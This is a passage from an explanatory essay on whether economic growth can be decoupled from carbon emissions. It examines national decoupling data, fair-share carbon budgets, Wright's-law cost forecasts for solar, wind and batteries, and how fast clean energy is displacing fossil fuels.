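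Three years is also a short period for judging a trend, since a cold winter or a dry year for hydropower can hide it. The United States dropped out of the IPCC's list because its emissions grew between 2015 and 2018, though more slowly than its GDP. Over the whole period from 2015 to 2023, its emissions fell. By ECIU's count, more than 20 of the 32 countries that decoupled before the Paris Agreement were still doing so afterwards. Most are European, including Germany, France, Spain, Poland and Sweden, according to *Economic growth has been linked to rising emissions for decades* (Gilliver, 2025). Lithuania, Latvia and Slovenia stopped decoupling.

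### Imports, flights, recessions and inflated GDP

Critics have four main complaints about the national figures, the most important of which is about imports. In November 2026 the climate scientist Corinne Le Quéré publicised the finding that 59 countries had cut fossil CO2 while their economies grew. In *A response to Corinne Le Quéré*, Parrique recalculated the figures with a database that traces emissions through international trade and covers 35 of the 59 countries individually. He counted all greenhouse gases up to 2024.

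In nine of the 35 countries, emissions at home fell but the footprint of what people consumed rose. It rose by 24% in Luxembourg, 11% in Bulgaria and Slovakia, 8% in Belgium, 6% in Hungary, 5% in Austria, 3% in Australia and South Korea, and 1% in Switzerland. ECIU lists five of these countries as consistent decouplers on consumption-based data. The two sources cover different years and gases, and Parrique's 2024 figures are estimates, so whether these countries decoupled depends on the dataset. In the other 26 countries, imports did not turn a fall in emissions at home into a rise in the consumption footprint.

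Trade therefore explains some, but not most, of the decoupling. Hubacek and colleagues found that the main cause was lower carbon intensity, both at home and in the countries that produce the imports. But imports limit what a government can achieve on its own. Production inside the UK accounts for at most 53% of the country's carbon footprint, according to Parrique, and the rest depends on how other countries make steel, clothes and electronics.

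Emissions from international flights and shipping are missing from most of the data. A flight from London to New York, for example, counts toward neither country's total. Adding these emissions would raise the totals of rich countries, whose people fly most, but would probably not reverse many of the trends.

Lilliestam (2023) reported in *Most industrialised countries have peaked carbon dioxide emissions during economic crises* that most of these peaks coincided with a crisis. In Romania, the extreme case, greenhouse gas emissions fell by 75% between 1990 and 2023. Parrique (2026) points out in *A response to Jonathan Aldred* that most of the cuts came in recessions, including 27% in the two years after communism collapsed, though The Guardian presented the country as a model of green growth. Regrowing forests account for some of the rest. Romania's consumption-based emissions per person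 rose from 3.6 tonnes in 1999 to 4.1 tonnes in 2023.

Ireland's GDP is a misleading measure of its growth because multinational companies book profits and own assets such as patents through Irish subsidiaries, which raises GDP far more than Irish incomes. The Breakthrough Institute, an American research group, reported that Ireland's consumption-based emissions fell by 52% between 2005 and 2019 while GDP grew by 89%. Researchers at three Irish universities replaced GDP with a measure of national income that removes most of the multinationals' effect, and found no sustained absolute decoupling between 1995 and 2023.

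The choice of starting year affects Ireland's result at least as much as the inflated GDP does. Irish emissions rose until the 2008 financial crisis and then fell, returning to about their 1995 level by 2023. The fall is therefore large when measured from 2005, but there is none when measured from 1995. Inflated GDP exaggerates the decoupling rate, but the fall in emissions since 2008 is real, though much of it only reversed the earlier rise.

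Similar problems affect other countries on a smaller scale. Statistical offices revise their definition of GDP every few decades, usually to include more activities. According to Parrique, a 2024 study by Gregor Semieniuk found that moving from one definition to the next shifts 10 to 15% of countries between relative decoupling and no decoupling.

### The best cases

The UK is probably the strongest example for defenders of green growth. Its territorial greenhouse gas emissions in 2024 were less than half their 1990 level, according to government statistics, while its economy was about 80% larger. Coal produced about 40% of British electricity in 2012, and the last coal power station closed in September 2024. Counting imports makes the decline in emissions smaller but does not eliminate it. Between 2013 and 2019, consumption-based CO2 fell by 3.1% a year and carbon intensity by 5.3%. Parrique's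 list of countries whose footprint rose between 2019 and 2024 does not include Britain.

A 3.1% annual fall in emissions is slightly more than the world needs for warming to peak at 1.9°C, but about half of what it needs for the UN's lowest-overshoot path. The UK began with many old coal plants to replace, which made its fastest cuts unusually easy. Mair suspects that several rich countries have also been making the easiest cuts first, and that progress will slow when they have to deal with heating, farming and heavy industry.

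Sweden had little coal power to close, because hydropower and nuclear reactors have long produced most of its electricity. It still cut the carbon intensity of its GDP by 3.4% a year between 2013 and 2019, and by 2022 it emitted 5.8 tonnes of CO2 per person on a consumption basis, less than the UK's 6.9. But its territorial emissions rose by about 7% in 2024, according to the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency, after the government sharply reduced the share of biofuel that companies must blend into petrol and diesel. The rise came from this policy change rather than from faster growth, which shows that decoupling can reverse when governments weaken the rules behind it.

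### Fast enough for a fair share?

*Is green growth happening?* (Vogel and Hickel, 2023) is the most influential attempt to test whether such countries are cutting emissions fast enough. It starts with 36 mostly industrialised countries that have special duties under the UN climate treaty. It then keeps only those whose GDP rose every year from 2013 to 2019, between the financial crisis and the pandemic, while their consumption-based CO2 fell steadily. The eleven that qualified were Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK.

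Next they gave each country a carbon budget. They took the IPCC's estimate of how much CO2 the world could emit from 2020 onward with a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C, and divided it among countries in proportion to their average population from 2020 to 2050. From each country's share they subtracted its emissions from 2020 to 2022. Then they drew an emissions path for each country that shifts smoothly from its recent trend to a steady percentage decline and uses up exactly the remaining budget.

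The UK shows why the required cuts are so large. The IPCC's budget was 500 billion tonnes, or roughly 57 tonnes per person. The average Briton emitted about 7 tonnes a year and had used some 20 tonnes by the end of 2022, leaving 37, a little over five years' worth. If emissions fall by a constant percentage each year, the total still to come is roughly this year's emissions divided by that percentage. To keep that total to about five years' worth, emissions must fall by nearly a fifth every year. Vogel and Hickel's more careful method gives 16% a year by 2025 and 22% by 2030. Most of the other ten countries emit more per person and have to cut faster.

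On average, the eleven countries had cut emissions by 1.6% a year. To stay within their shares, they needed annual cuts of 30% by 2025 and 38% by 2030. To keep their economies growing at the same time, they needed to decouple ten times faster by 2025. At their past pace, they would on average take 223 years to cut emissions by 95% and would emit 27 times their share in that time. Vogel and Hickel conclude that rich countries have not achieved green growth and are very unlikely to do so.

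### Testing the result

The figure of 223 years assumes that each country cuts its emissions by a constant percentage each year, so the cuts get smaller in tonnes as emissions fall. At 1.6% a year, a 95% cut takes about 186 years. The average across countries is higher, at 223 years, because the slowest would need up to 369. If a country instead cut the same number of tonnes each year, equal to 1.6% of its current emissions, it would reach a 95% cut in about 60 years. For the UK, a constant percentage gives about 95 years and constant tonnes about 31. Neither assumption is a forecast, and rates change. The UK's consumption-based emissions fell by 2.1% a year from 2005 to 2015, and by 3.1% a year from 2013 to 2019.

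The required rates of emission cuts depend far more on the carbon budget than on past trends, and sharing that budget by population is a moral choice. Vogel and Hickel call this a minimum for fairness, because it ignores everything that rich countries emitted before 2020. If shares were based on current emissions instead, rich countries could cut at about the same rate as everyone else, but an Indian would be entitled to far less CO2 than a Canadian, which is hard to call fair. However, a rich country could meet part of its fair share by paying for faster cuts in poorer countries, instead of cutting only its own emissions.

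Vogel and Hickel also ruled out any plan in which a country exceeds its carbon budget and later removes more CO2 than it emits. They allowed removal only to balance emissions that a country cannot eliminate. This is prudent, since no one knows whether large-scale removal will work, but it makes their standard stricter than the UN's lowest-overshoot path, which depends on large removals later this century.

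The extreme numbers come mostly from the 1.5°C target. When Vogel and Hickel repeated the analysis for 1.7°C, emissions cuts still had to be more than eight times faster on average by 2025, and twelve times faster by 2030. The UK had to double its rate of cuts by 2025 and triple it by 2030, to roughly 9% a year. The average decoupling rate had to almost quadruple by 2025. These rates are very demanding, but for the best performers they are at least in the range that planners discuss.

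Even if a country lowered its carbon intensity by 5.3% a year, as fast as the UK did, its GDP would have to shrink by about 26% a year to cut emissions by 30% a year. Romania's emissions fell by only about 15% a year during its collapse of 1990 to 1992, a catastrophe no one would choose. By the end of 2025, no rich country had come near a 30% annual cut.

Vogel and Hickel reject this kind of arithmetic because degrowth would first cut SUVs, private jets, air travel and industrial meat, so carbon intensity would fall faster too. The correction is fair, but it does not close the gap. They cite a plan for 30 European countries that would cut energy demand by 55% by 2050, with about half of the saving from sufficiency. The plan comes close to a fair share for 1.5°C but falls short because it leaves out emissions from imports and assumes that the big cuts have already begun. They also concede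 that for the highest emitters, such as Belgium and the United States, even ambitious cuts in demand might not reduce emissions fast enough.

If every available policy fails a standard, that standard cannot show which policy is better. Vogel and Hickel reply that the size of the gap is itself the reason to reduce demand. Countries can replace power stations, boilers and cars only as fast as factories and workers allow, and using less energy reduces the amount that clean sources must supply. This argument holds for any target, even an easier one. It supports lower energy demand in rich countries, but not necessarily lower GDP, which Vogel and Hickel themselves say cannot be deduced from an emissions path.

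In a 2024 paper that Parrique describes in his reply to Aldred, he and Jean Cuny calculated what the EU would need to do to meet a less extreme target, its own goal of cutting emissions to 55% below 1990 levels by 2030. If GDP grew by 2% a year, carbon intensity would have to fall two to four times faster than it did in the 2010s. If carbon intensity kept falling at its 2010s pace, GDP would have to shrink by 2% a year. The calculation leaves out imports, and the goal is weaker than a fair share would require.

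## Will clean technology keep getting cheaper?

If the world economy keeps growing by 3% a year, carbon intensity must fall two to three times as fast as it did in 2025 to follow the UN's paths. Defenders of green growth think this is possible largely because solar panels, wind turbines and batteries have become so cheap. Many of them expect prices to keep falling, based mainly on a rule that an aircraft engineer proposed in 1936.

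### Wright's law

Theodore Wright noticed that whenever an aircraft factory doubled the total number of planes it had built, the cost of each plane fell by about the same percentage. The general form of his rule is:

cost = initial cost × (cumulative production / initial production)^(−b)

Cumulative production counts every unit ever made, and b measures how strongly cost responds to it. The learning rate is the percentage fall in cost with each doubling, which equals 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, the learning rate is about 20%. At that rate, a battery that initially costs $1,000 will cost $800 after one doubling, $640 after two and $512 after three, a fall of 49%. After ten doublings it will cost $107, a fall of 89%.

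Costs fall quickly only while production grows quickly, because each doubling of capacity takes more production than the last. The world had 2,392 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity at the end of 2025, after adding 511 GW that year. If it keeps adding 511 GW a year, the next doubling will take almost five years and the one after that more than nine.

### What clean technology costs now

The average large solar plant that opened in 2025 produces electricity for $44 per megawatt-hour (MWh), and the average onshore wind farm for $33, according to *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora 2026), a survey for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). These are levelised costs, which spread the expense of building, financing and running a plant over all the electricity it will produce. Since 2010, the levelised cost has fallen by 89% for solar and 71% for onshore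 wind. More than nine in ten of the large renewable plants that opened in 2025 produce electricity at a lower cost than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant in the same market.

Equipment prices have fallen at different speeds.

| Technology | Price or cost | Fall since 2010 | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules (finished panels) | $0.08 per watt in 2024 | About 20% a year | 26% |
| Large solar plants, installed | $667 per kilowatt in 2025 | 88% | 34% |
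| Onshore wind farms, installed | $976 per kilowatt in 2025 | 59% | 25% |
| Lithium-ion battery packs | $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025 | 93% | About 20% |
| Four-hour grid batteries, installed | $140 per kilowatt-hour in 2025 | 95% | – |

The figures for installed plants and grid batteries come from Dardour and colleagues. The 26% for modules comes from the solar industry's own roadmap, ITRPV (2026), as reported in TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025*. The module price comes from TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Outlines Key PV Technology & Market Trends*, and the yearly fall comes from the Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026). Battery packs cost $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010, according to Colin McKerracher of the research firm BloombergNEF. Micah Ziegler and Jessika Trancik (2021) estimated the battery learning rate from the prices of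 lithium-ion cells between 1992 and 2016.

Electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen from water, have no comparable record of falling costs. In 2025 the IEA put the cost of installing one at roughly $600 to $1,200 per kilowatt in China and $2,000 or more elsewhere.

A learning rate depends on whose production one counts. When Dardour and colleagues compared the cost of solar plants in each region with the capacity installed there, they got 15% for Brazil, 22% for China and 49% for Europe. Europe's rate is higher because it already had a lot of solar power in 2010, so its capacity has doubled only a few times since, while Chinese factories made panels cheaper for everyone. Panels are traded worldwide, so their cost follows world production.

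### How much of the fall is a price war?

Solar module prices fell by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024. World solar capacity did not quite double in that time, so a learning rate of 26% would explain a fall of about a quarter. The end of a polysilicon shortage explains some of the rest. The average price of polysilicon, the raw material for most solar cells, fell from $38.52 a kilogram in 2022 to $5.44 in 2024.

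Dardour and colleagues attribute the price fall mainly to Chinese manufacturers, who built far more factories than the market needed and often sold modules near or below cost. Prices fell so low that they threatened the survival of manufacturers in every region, according to IEA PVPS's *Trends 2025* (2025), the yearly review of the IEA's solar research programme.

Companies cannot sell below cost for long. Investment in clean-technology factories fell by more than half between 2023 and the end of 2025. Solar module prices in Europe rose by 5 to 14% in the first quarter of 2026, and in April China ended a tax rebate on exports of some solar products.

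Suppose the 2024 price was 30% below what a financially healthy manufacturer needs. At a 26% learning rate, production costs would fall by that much after a little more than one doubling of cumulative installations, which would take five or six years at today's rate of installation. Prices would stay flat in the meantime, even though the technology was still improving.

Batteries have a similar problem. Pack prices fell 8% in 2025 even though battery metals became more expensive, partly because of overcapacity and fierce competition, according to BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025). Makers also switched to lithium iron phosphate, a cheaper chemistry without cobalt or nickel, and that saving should last. BloombergNEF expected prices to fall only another 3% in 2026, according to EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF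 Forecasts* (2025).

### How well the rule forecasts

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested Wright's law against five other rules for forecasting technology costs in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They collected yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. For each past year, they fitted all six rules to the data up to that year and compared the forecasts with actual later costs.

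Wright's law did best, followed closely by a general version of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year regardless of production. The two are hard to tell apart because the production of most technologies grows at a fairly steady rate. If cumulative production doubles every three years, a 20% fall in cost per doubling is the same as a fall of about 7% per year.

Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 (range 3 to 12 cents) and 2 cents in 2030 (range 0.4 to 11 cents). They estimated that large plants cost about two-thirds as much, which implies 4 cents in 2020, or roughly 5 to 6 cents in 2025 dollars. According to IRENA, the actual average for large plants was 6.1 cents.

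In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how large such errors should be. They treated cost as a random walk with a trend, in which the logarithm of cost changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks add up. For a forecast τ years ahead, with the trend estimated from m years of data, the expected squared error is proportional to τ + τ²/m. The first term comes from the accumulated shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. With five years of data, the typical error is about nine times as large 20 years ahead as it is one year ahead.

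Farmer and Lafond then made more than 6,000 forecasts of past costs for 53 technologies. The errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected, because good years tend to follow good years. Once they allowed for this, the errors closely matched the predicted distribution, a bell curve with fat tails. Costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond about eleven years. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) repeated this test with Wright's law in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* Their errors were usually similar in size to those from Moore's law, and in the same direction.

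Solar module prices have fallen faster than Farmer and Lafond forecast. From a 2013 price of $0.82 per watt, they expected a fall of about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that the price would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. Their trend implies about $0.15 in 2030, but the price had already reached $0.08 by 2024. Adjusted for inflation, the 2024 price is close to the bottom of their 95% range for that year. The price war explains part of the gap, but prices would probably have been below the central forecast without it.

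Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies but dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil, maize, gas-fired power stations and nuclear electricity. So their results show that technologies which are already improving tend to keep improving, but not how to tell in advance which technologies will improve.

### Why solar panels get cheaper and reactors do not

Nuclear power and solar power both began in the 1950s, but US nuclear electricity has become two to three times more expensive. For several decades, experts underestimated its cost by a factor of about three.

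*Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonization* (Charlie Wilson and colleagues, 2020) compares energy technologies by unit size and finds that smaller ones tend to have higher learning rates, spread faster and carry less risk for investors. *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt, 2020) adds two other features that help explain the differences: how complex the design is and how much engineers must adapt it to each site. Solar modules are simple and standard. Wind turbines are more complex, but manufacturers can sell one model for many sites. Nuclear plants are both complex and heavily customised.

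A technology's size matters because it determines how often people repeat the work of making it. Manufacturers shipped 706 GW of solar panels in 2025, or about 1.4 billion panels of 500 watts each. A factory can change one step in the process, see the result within weeks and apply a successful change to millions of panels. Companies worldwide start building only a handful of nuclear reactors in a typical year, and each takes most of a decade to finish. By the time the next project can use what was learned, the builders have often changed, and sometimes the safety rules have too.

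Nuclear construction costs should have been easier to control in France, which built 58 reactors from a few standard designs, mostly within about 15 years, for a single state-owned utility. But Arnulf Grubler (2010) estimated in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* that costs per kilowatt roughly tripled between the first reactors and the last, after inflation. Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque (2015) used official accounts published later and found a much smaller rise. They also found that reactors became cheaper when builders repeated the same design. France lost much of this benefit because it kept moving to larger and newer designs.

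Safety rules and management also raised the cost of nuclear plants. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that most of the increase in the United States between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as engineering and on-site supervision. Jessica Lovering and colleagues (2016) found that costs fell in South Korea, which kept building similar reactors. Nuclear power can therefore get cheaper when builders repeat a design. Companies that want to make small reactors in factories are counting on this, but no one has yet built enough of them to test it.

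### Does building more make technology cheaper?

Wright's law is a correlation, and falling costs could also cause production to rise, because people buy more of something when it gets cheaper. In *The Perils of the Learning Model* (2014), the economist William Nordhaus argued that this effect makes estimated learning rates too high, because data on cost and production alone cannot separate learning from progress that would have happened anyway.

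Suppose that better materials from other industries cut a product's cost by 10% a year, whatever its makers do, and that the lower price raises production by 30% a year. A plot of cost against cumulative production would show a learning rate of about 24%, although production had contributed nothing. A government that subsidised the product to make it cheaper would be wasting its money. Nagy and colleagues also had difficulty separating the effect of production from a trend over time. A rule from Nordhaus that combines the two fitted past data well but forecast badly, so they dropped it from their comparison.

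In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer studied American military production in the Second World War as a case in which demand did not depend on price. The government ordered aircraft, ships and vehicles because it needed them to fight, so cheaper production could not have been the main reason for the orders. The researchers concluded that experience and a general trend over time each accounted for roughly half of the fall in costs.

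If the same split applied to solar power, an observed learning rate of 20% would mean that an extra doubling lowers cost by only about 11%. Wartime factories are an imperfect guide to solar ones, since the government also paid for much of the wartime expansion. But there is other evidence that costs fall for more than one reason. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik (2018) traced the fall in module costs to particular changes in design and manufacturing. They found that public and private research mattered most before 2001, and larger factories more afterwards.

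This dispute also matters for estimating how slower growth would affect panel prices. If a smaller world economy bought only half as many panels in total by some date, cumulative production would be one doubling behind. Each panel would then cost 25% more if production explained all of a 20% learning rate, and about 12% more if it explained half. That increase is real but modest, and governments could avoid it by building as much clean power as they would have with faster growth.

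### The saving from a fast transition

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) makes the most ambitious use of Wright's law, to estimate what replacing fossil fuels would cost. It starts from three scenarios for world energy up to 2070. Clean energy replaces fossil fuels by around 2050 in the Fast Transition and by around 2070 in the Slow Transition, while fossil fuels remain dominant in the No Transition scenario. All three deliver the same energy services, such as heat and transport, which grow by 2% a year, so none of the savings come from people using fewer of these services.

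Next they forecast the costs of solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers using a version of Wright's law with random shocks, based on the work of Farmer and Lafond. Oil, coal and gas prices, after inflation, are about where they were 140 years ago, so they modelled these prices as moving up and down without a long-term trend. They then simulated many possible futures and added up the yearly costs of the energy system, discounting them to give later costs less weight.

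The Fast Transition was cheaper than No Transition in about 80% of the simulations. The expected saving was about $12 trillion at a discount rate of 1.4% a year and about $5 trillion at 5%, before counting any benefit to the climate. The Slow Transition saved less because the world bought fossil fuels for longer. A nuclear-led transition would cost about $25 trillion more than No Transition.

The fast scenario is cheaper on average, but its cost is less certain. By 2050, its solar electricity could cost anything from $2 to $40 per MWh. Way and colleagues assumed that the unit cost of electricity networks would stay constant, and their model did not let the world switch to something cheaper if a technology cost more than expected. They left out energy efficiency and heat pumps for lack of data, which probably makes their estimate of the saving too low.

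They repeated the calculation with Moore's law and reached similar conclusions, which partly answers Nordhaus. If costs fall with time alone, clean energy still becomes cheap and replacing fossil fuels still saves money, but there is no longer an argument for building early to bring prices down.

Their approach has predicted solar costs reasonably well so far. World solar capacity more than tripled between 2020 and 2025. At a learning rate of 20%, that implies the cost of solar electricity should have fallen by about 32%, and it actually fell by 28%, from $61 to $44 per MWh. But all of that fall came before 2024, and the cost has not changed since 2023 even though capacity has grown by about 70%. Costs have fallen much faster for grid batteries, by almost 30% in 2025 alone.

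Way and colleagues warned that their forecasts for electrolysers were the least reliable, because the price record is short and erratic. The fast scenario still relies on electrolysers growing exponentially for two decades to provide long-term storage and supply the uses that are hard to run on electricity. Neither electrolyser costs outside China nor the pace of construction has followed that scenario.

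Meanwhile, fossil power has become more expensive. A turbine shortage has roughly doubled the cost of building a gas plant in the United States, to about $2,400 per kilowatt. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in early 2026 then raised fuel prices across Asia and Europe. Higher fossil costs widen the advantage of a fast transition, though in the model such price spikes are temporary.

### What could stop the fall

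Costs cannot fall forever, and many of the models that inform the IPCC set a floor below which a technology's cost cannot go. Way and colleagues found that the cost of solar power had repeatedly fallen below these floors. They also collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and the highest was under 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. This record is a good reason to distrust floors that modellers choose without evidence, but it doesn't show that solar has no floor.

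The cost of materials is the most obvious thing that could stop clean technology from getting cheaper. Solar cells used about 8,600 tonnes of silver in 2024, nearly 28% of the world's supply, according to TaiyangNews' *Solar PV Industry Sets 703 GW Shipment Record in 2024* (2025). That is 12 milligrams per watt, or about a seventh of the module's price at the silver prices of the time. Silver prices rose in early 2026, which pushed up the price of cells. Manufacturers are responding by using less silver and replacing some of it with copper. In 2025 they shipped about as many modules as in 2024 but used less silver, according to PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026).

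The costs of land, labour and paperwork are harder to reduce. In the countries that Dardour and colleagues examined, modules and inverters (which convert the current for the grid) make up on average only 35% of the cost of a large solar plant, so halving their price would cut the total by only about 17%. The rest is mostly frames, cables, grid connections, installation, permits and profit margins. Many of these costs are local and specific to each site, like those of a reactor, so there is less reason to expect them to fall steadily. A solar plant costs $533 per kilowatt in China and $1,180 in the United States, a difference partly due to American tariffs.

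Interest rates can matter more than any of this, because solar plants need no fuel and nearly all their costs come at the start. In 2025 the cost of building solar plants fell by 6%, but their electricity became no cheaper because higher financing costs in China offset the saving. The cost of capital, after inflation, is around 3% a year in countries such as Australia and above 10% in the riskiest economies. A plant with average building costs, running costs and output, paid off over 25 years, produces electricity for about $35 per MWh at a 3% cost of capital and $59 at 10%.

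Poor countries, where energy demand will grow most, therefore pay the most for identical equipment. Governments can use long-term contracts that guarantee the price to make finance cheaper and so lower the cost of electricity by 30 to 40%, according to research that Dardour and colleagues cite.

IRENA itself projects slower progress. The cost of building a solar plant would fall from $667 per kilowatt in 2025 to $407 in 2030 and $351 in 2035, and the cost of building an onshore wind farm would fall from $976 to $792 per kilowatt between 2025 and 2035. Dardour and colleagues describe these figures as indicative because trade and industrial policy could raise or lower them.

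The levelised cost of solar power also leaves out the cost of supplying electricity after sunset. When a country has only a few solar plants, existing power stations fill the gap. Solar panels all produce at midday, so as solar's share grows, the midday price of electricity falls towards zero or below it, and each new plant earns less. The grid then needs more storage, transmission lines or backup plants.

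Cheap batteries have cut the cost of steady solar power. About a quarter of the large solar plants that opened in 2025 included batteries. At sunny sites, electricity from a plant with enough panels and batteries to deliver steady power 95% of the time cost more than $100 per MWh in 2020 and between $54 and $82 in 2025. A project in Abu Dhabi will combine 5.2 GW of panels with 19 GWh of batteries to supply 1 GW day and night. Dardour and colleagues put its cost at about $70 per MWh, and the Energy Transitions Commission at about $55, assuming a 5% cost of capital. Electricity from new gas plants costs $50 to $60 per MWh where gas is cheap and close to $100 in Germany, Italy and Japan.

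Batteries that last a few hours can cover a desert night, but they cannot carry power from July to January in northern Europe, where winter days are short and calm weather can stop wind turbines for several days. Firm power therefore costs more from wind than from solar, although combining the two lowers the cost of both. Dardour and colleagues report an industry estimate that systems storing energy for 100 hours could cost $26 to $38 per kilowatt-hour by 2030, but companies have built few of them. The evidence that costs will keep falling is much weaker for the last part of the electricity supply in cloudy countries than for solar panels.

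## Is clean energy spreading fast enough to push fossil fuels out?

Cheap solar panels lower emissions only if people burn less coal, oil or gas because of them. When energy demand rises, fossil fuel use falls only by the amount that new clean energy exceeds the increase. In 2025, clean electricity grew by slightly more than electricity demand, but growth in clean energy still falls short of growth in total energy demand.

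### Electricity in 2025

World electricity demand grew by 849 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, to 31,779 TWh, according to Argus Media, citing *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by the British think tank Ember. Solar output rose by 636 TWh and wind output by about 205 TWh, together covering 99% of the growth. Nuclear power, hydropower and other clean sources added about 46 TWh, so fossil generation fell by 38 TWh, or 0.2%. The International Energy Agency puts the rise in solar slightly lower, at 600 TWh, but agrees that clean output grew by more than total supply.

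Fossil generation had paused or fallen in four earlier years this century. According to Carbon Brief's *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’*, Ember attributes those cases to economic crises and other one-off events, but the 2025 fall to a lasting shift to clean power. The fall was small enough that if demand had grown by 3% instead of 2.8%, fossil generation would have risen by about as much as it fell. Demand also grew more slowly than in 2024, partly because India and Southeast Asia needed less cooling.

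### The rest of the energy system

Electricity supplies only about 22% of the energy that people and businesses use. Most cars, boilers and furnaces still burn fuel directly, and a new wind farm doesn't reduce how much they burn until their owners replace them with electric ones.

Low-emission sources met nearly 60% of the growth in total energy demand in 2025, according to the IEA, and solar alone met more than a quarter. Fossil fuels met the rest, so the world used more oil, gas and coal than the year before. *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026) reports figures from the Energy Institute, a professional body, showing every major energy source at a record high.

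Such totals make fossil fuels look harder to replace than they are, because about two-thirds of the energy in the fuels escapes as waste heat. Evans and Nam cite an estimate that 105 units of energy go into the world's transport and only 20 come out as movement. An electric car wastes far less, so a unit of clean electricity can replace several units of oil.

Counting emissions avoids this problem. In *Nature Climate Change* in November 2026, Corinne Le Quéré and colleagues estimated that growth in solar, wind and electric vehicles now offsets about two-thirds of the CO2 emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026).

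A rough calculation for 2025 gives a similar answer. In *What if the world hadn't built wind and solar?*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather (2026) modelled a world in which wind and solar stopped growing in 2005 and each country filled the gap with its own mix of coal, gas and oil. Power stations would then have emitted 3.7 billion tonnes more CO2 in 2025. Wind and solar generated about 5,400 TWh more in 2025 than in 2005, so each extra megawatt-hour avoided roughly 0.7 tonnes. At that rate, the 841 TWh added in 2025 avoided nearly 0.6 billion tonnes. Emissions from burning fuel still rose by 185 million tonnes, according to the IEA. Without that year's added wind and solar, they would have risen by about 760 million tonnes, so the additions offset about three-quarters of the increase.

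If clean technology offsets two-thirds of the emissions growth from rising demand, emissions stop rising when yearly clean additions are 1.5 times as large, or when demand growth slows by a third. Suppose only wind and solar were holding emissions down, and demand pushed emissions up as much as in 2025. Cutting fossil CO2 by 2.7% a year, the pace of the UN's path to a 1.9°C peak, would then take yearly additions about three times as large as in 2025. The lowest-overshoot path would take additions five times as large. If demand growth added no emissions, these multiples would drop to a little under two and a little under four. Slower demand growth would therefore help proportionally more when the target is modest.

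Estimates of avoided emissions vary widely because they use different baselines. The IEA counts clean technology installed since 2019, including nuclear reactors, electric cars and heat pumps, and estimates 3 billion tonnes a year. *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* gives 10.3 billion tonnes, which is about the result of counting all clean electricity, including power from old dams and reactors. Hausfather estimates a total of 23 billion tonnes for 2006 to 2025. That total would be 15 billion if gas alone had filled the gap left without clean energy, and 30 billion if coal alone had.

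All these calculations assume that people would have used as much electricity without the new sources. If power had been scarcer and more expensive, they would have used less, so the true savings are probably somewhat smaller.

### The dip in 2026

Global Carbon Budget projects that fossil CO2 will fall by 0.4% in 2026, with an uncertainty range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise. The projected fall depends on a 1.9% drop in CO2 from oil, because CO2 from gas falls by only 0.3% and CO2 from coal rises by 0.6%.

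Oil produces about a third of fossil CO2, so the fall in oil emissions takes roughly 0.6% off the total, which is more than the whole dip. If oil emissions had stayed level, the total would have risen by about 0.2%. If they had grown by 0.7%, as oil demand did in 2025, the total would have risen by about 0.4%, as energy-related CO2 did that year. Without the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, emissions would probably have risen in 2026 much as they did in 2025.

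Some of the decline in oil demand would have happened anyway, because drivers bought more than 20 million electric cars in 2025, about a quarter of all new cars. But the IEA expects oil demand to rebound in 2027, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Oil Demand Falls for the First Time Since COVID*. Past oil shocks had lasting effects as well as temporary ones, because governments and companies bought different machines afterwards. Simon Evans (2026) of Carbon Brief reports that, in its new *World Energy Outlook*, the IEA treats 2025 as a possible peak year for CO2 and expects the crisis to speed up the switch to electricity. But nearly all the scenarios compared in Resources for the Future's *Global Energy Outlook 2026* put the peak between 2030 and 2035.

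### How long can solar keep growing this fast?

New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow in absolute terms at first, then fast, and then it tails off as the market fills up. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

share = ceiling / (1 + e^(−r × (year − midpoint)))

Here r is the early growth rate, and the midpoint is the year the technology reaches half its ceiling. The share's proportional growth each year is about r × (1 − share/ceiling). The yearly gain in percentage points is largest at the midpoint, where it equals r × ceiling / 4.

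It is almost impossible to predict a technology's final market share from its early growth. Suppose two technologies both start out growing at 30% a year, but one will level off at 20% of the market and the other at 60%. When each has a 1% share, the first grows by 28.5% a year and the second by 29.5%, a difference that one cloudy summer could hide. At their fastest, the first gains 1.5 percentage points of market share a year and the second gains 4.5.

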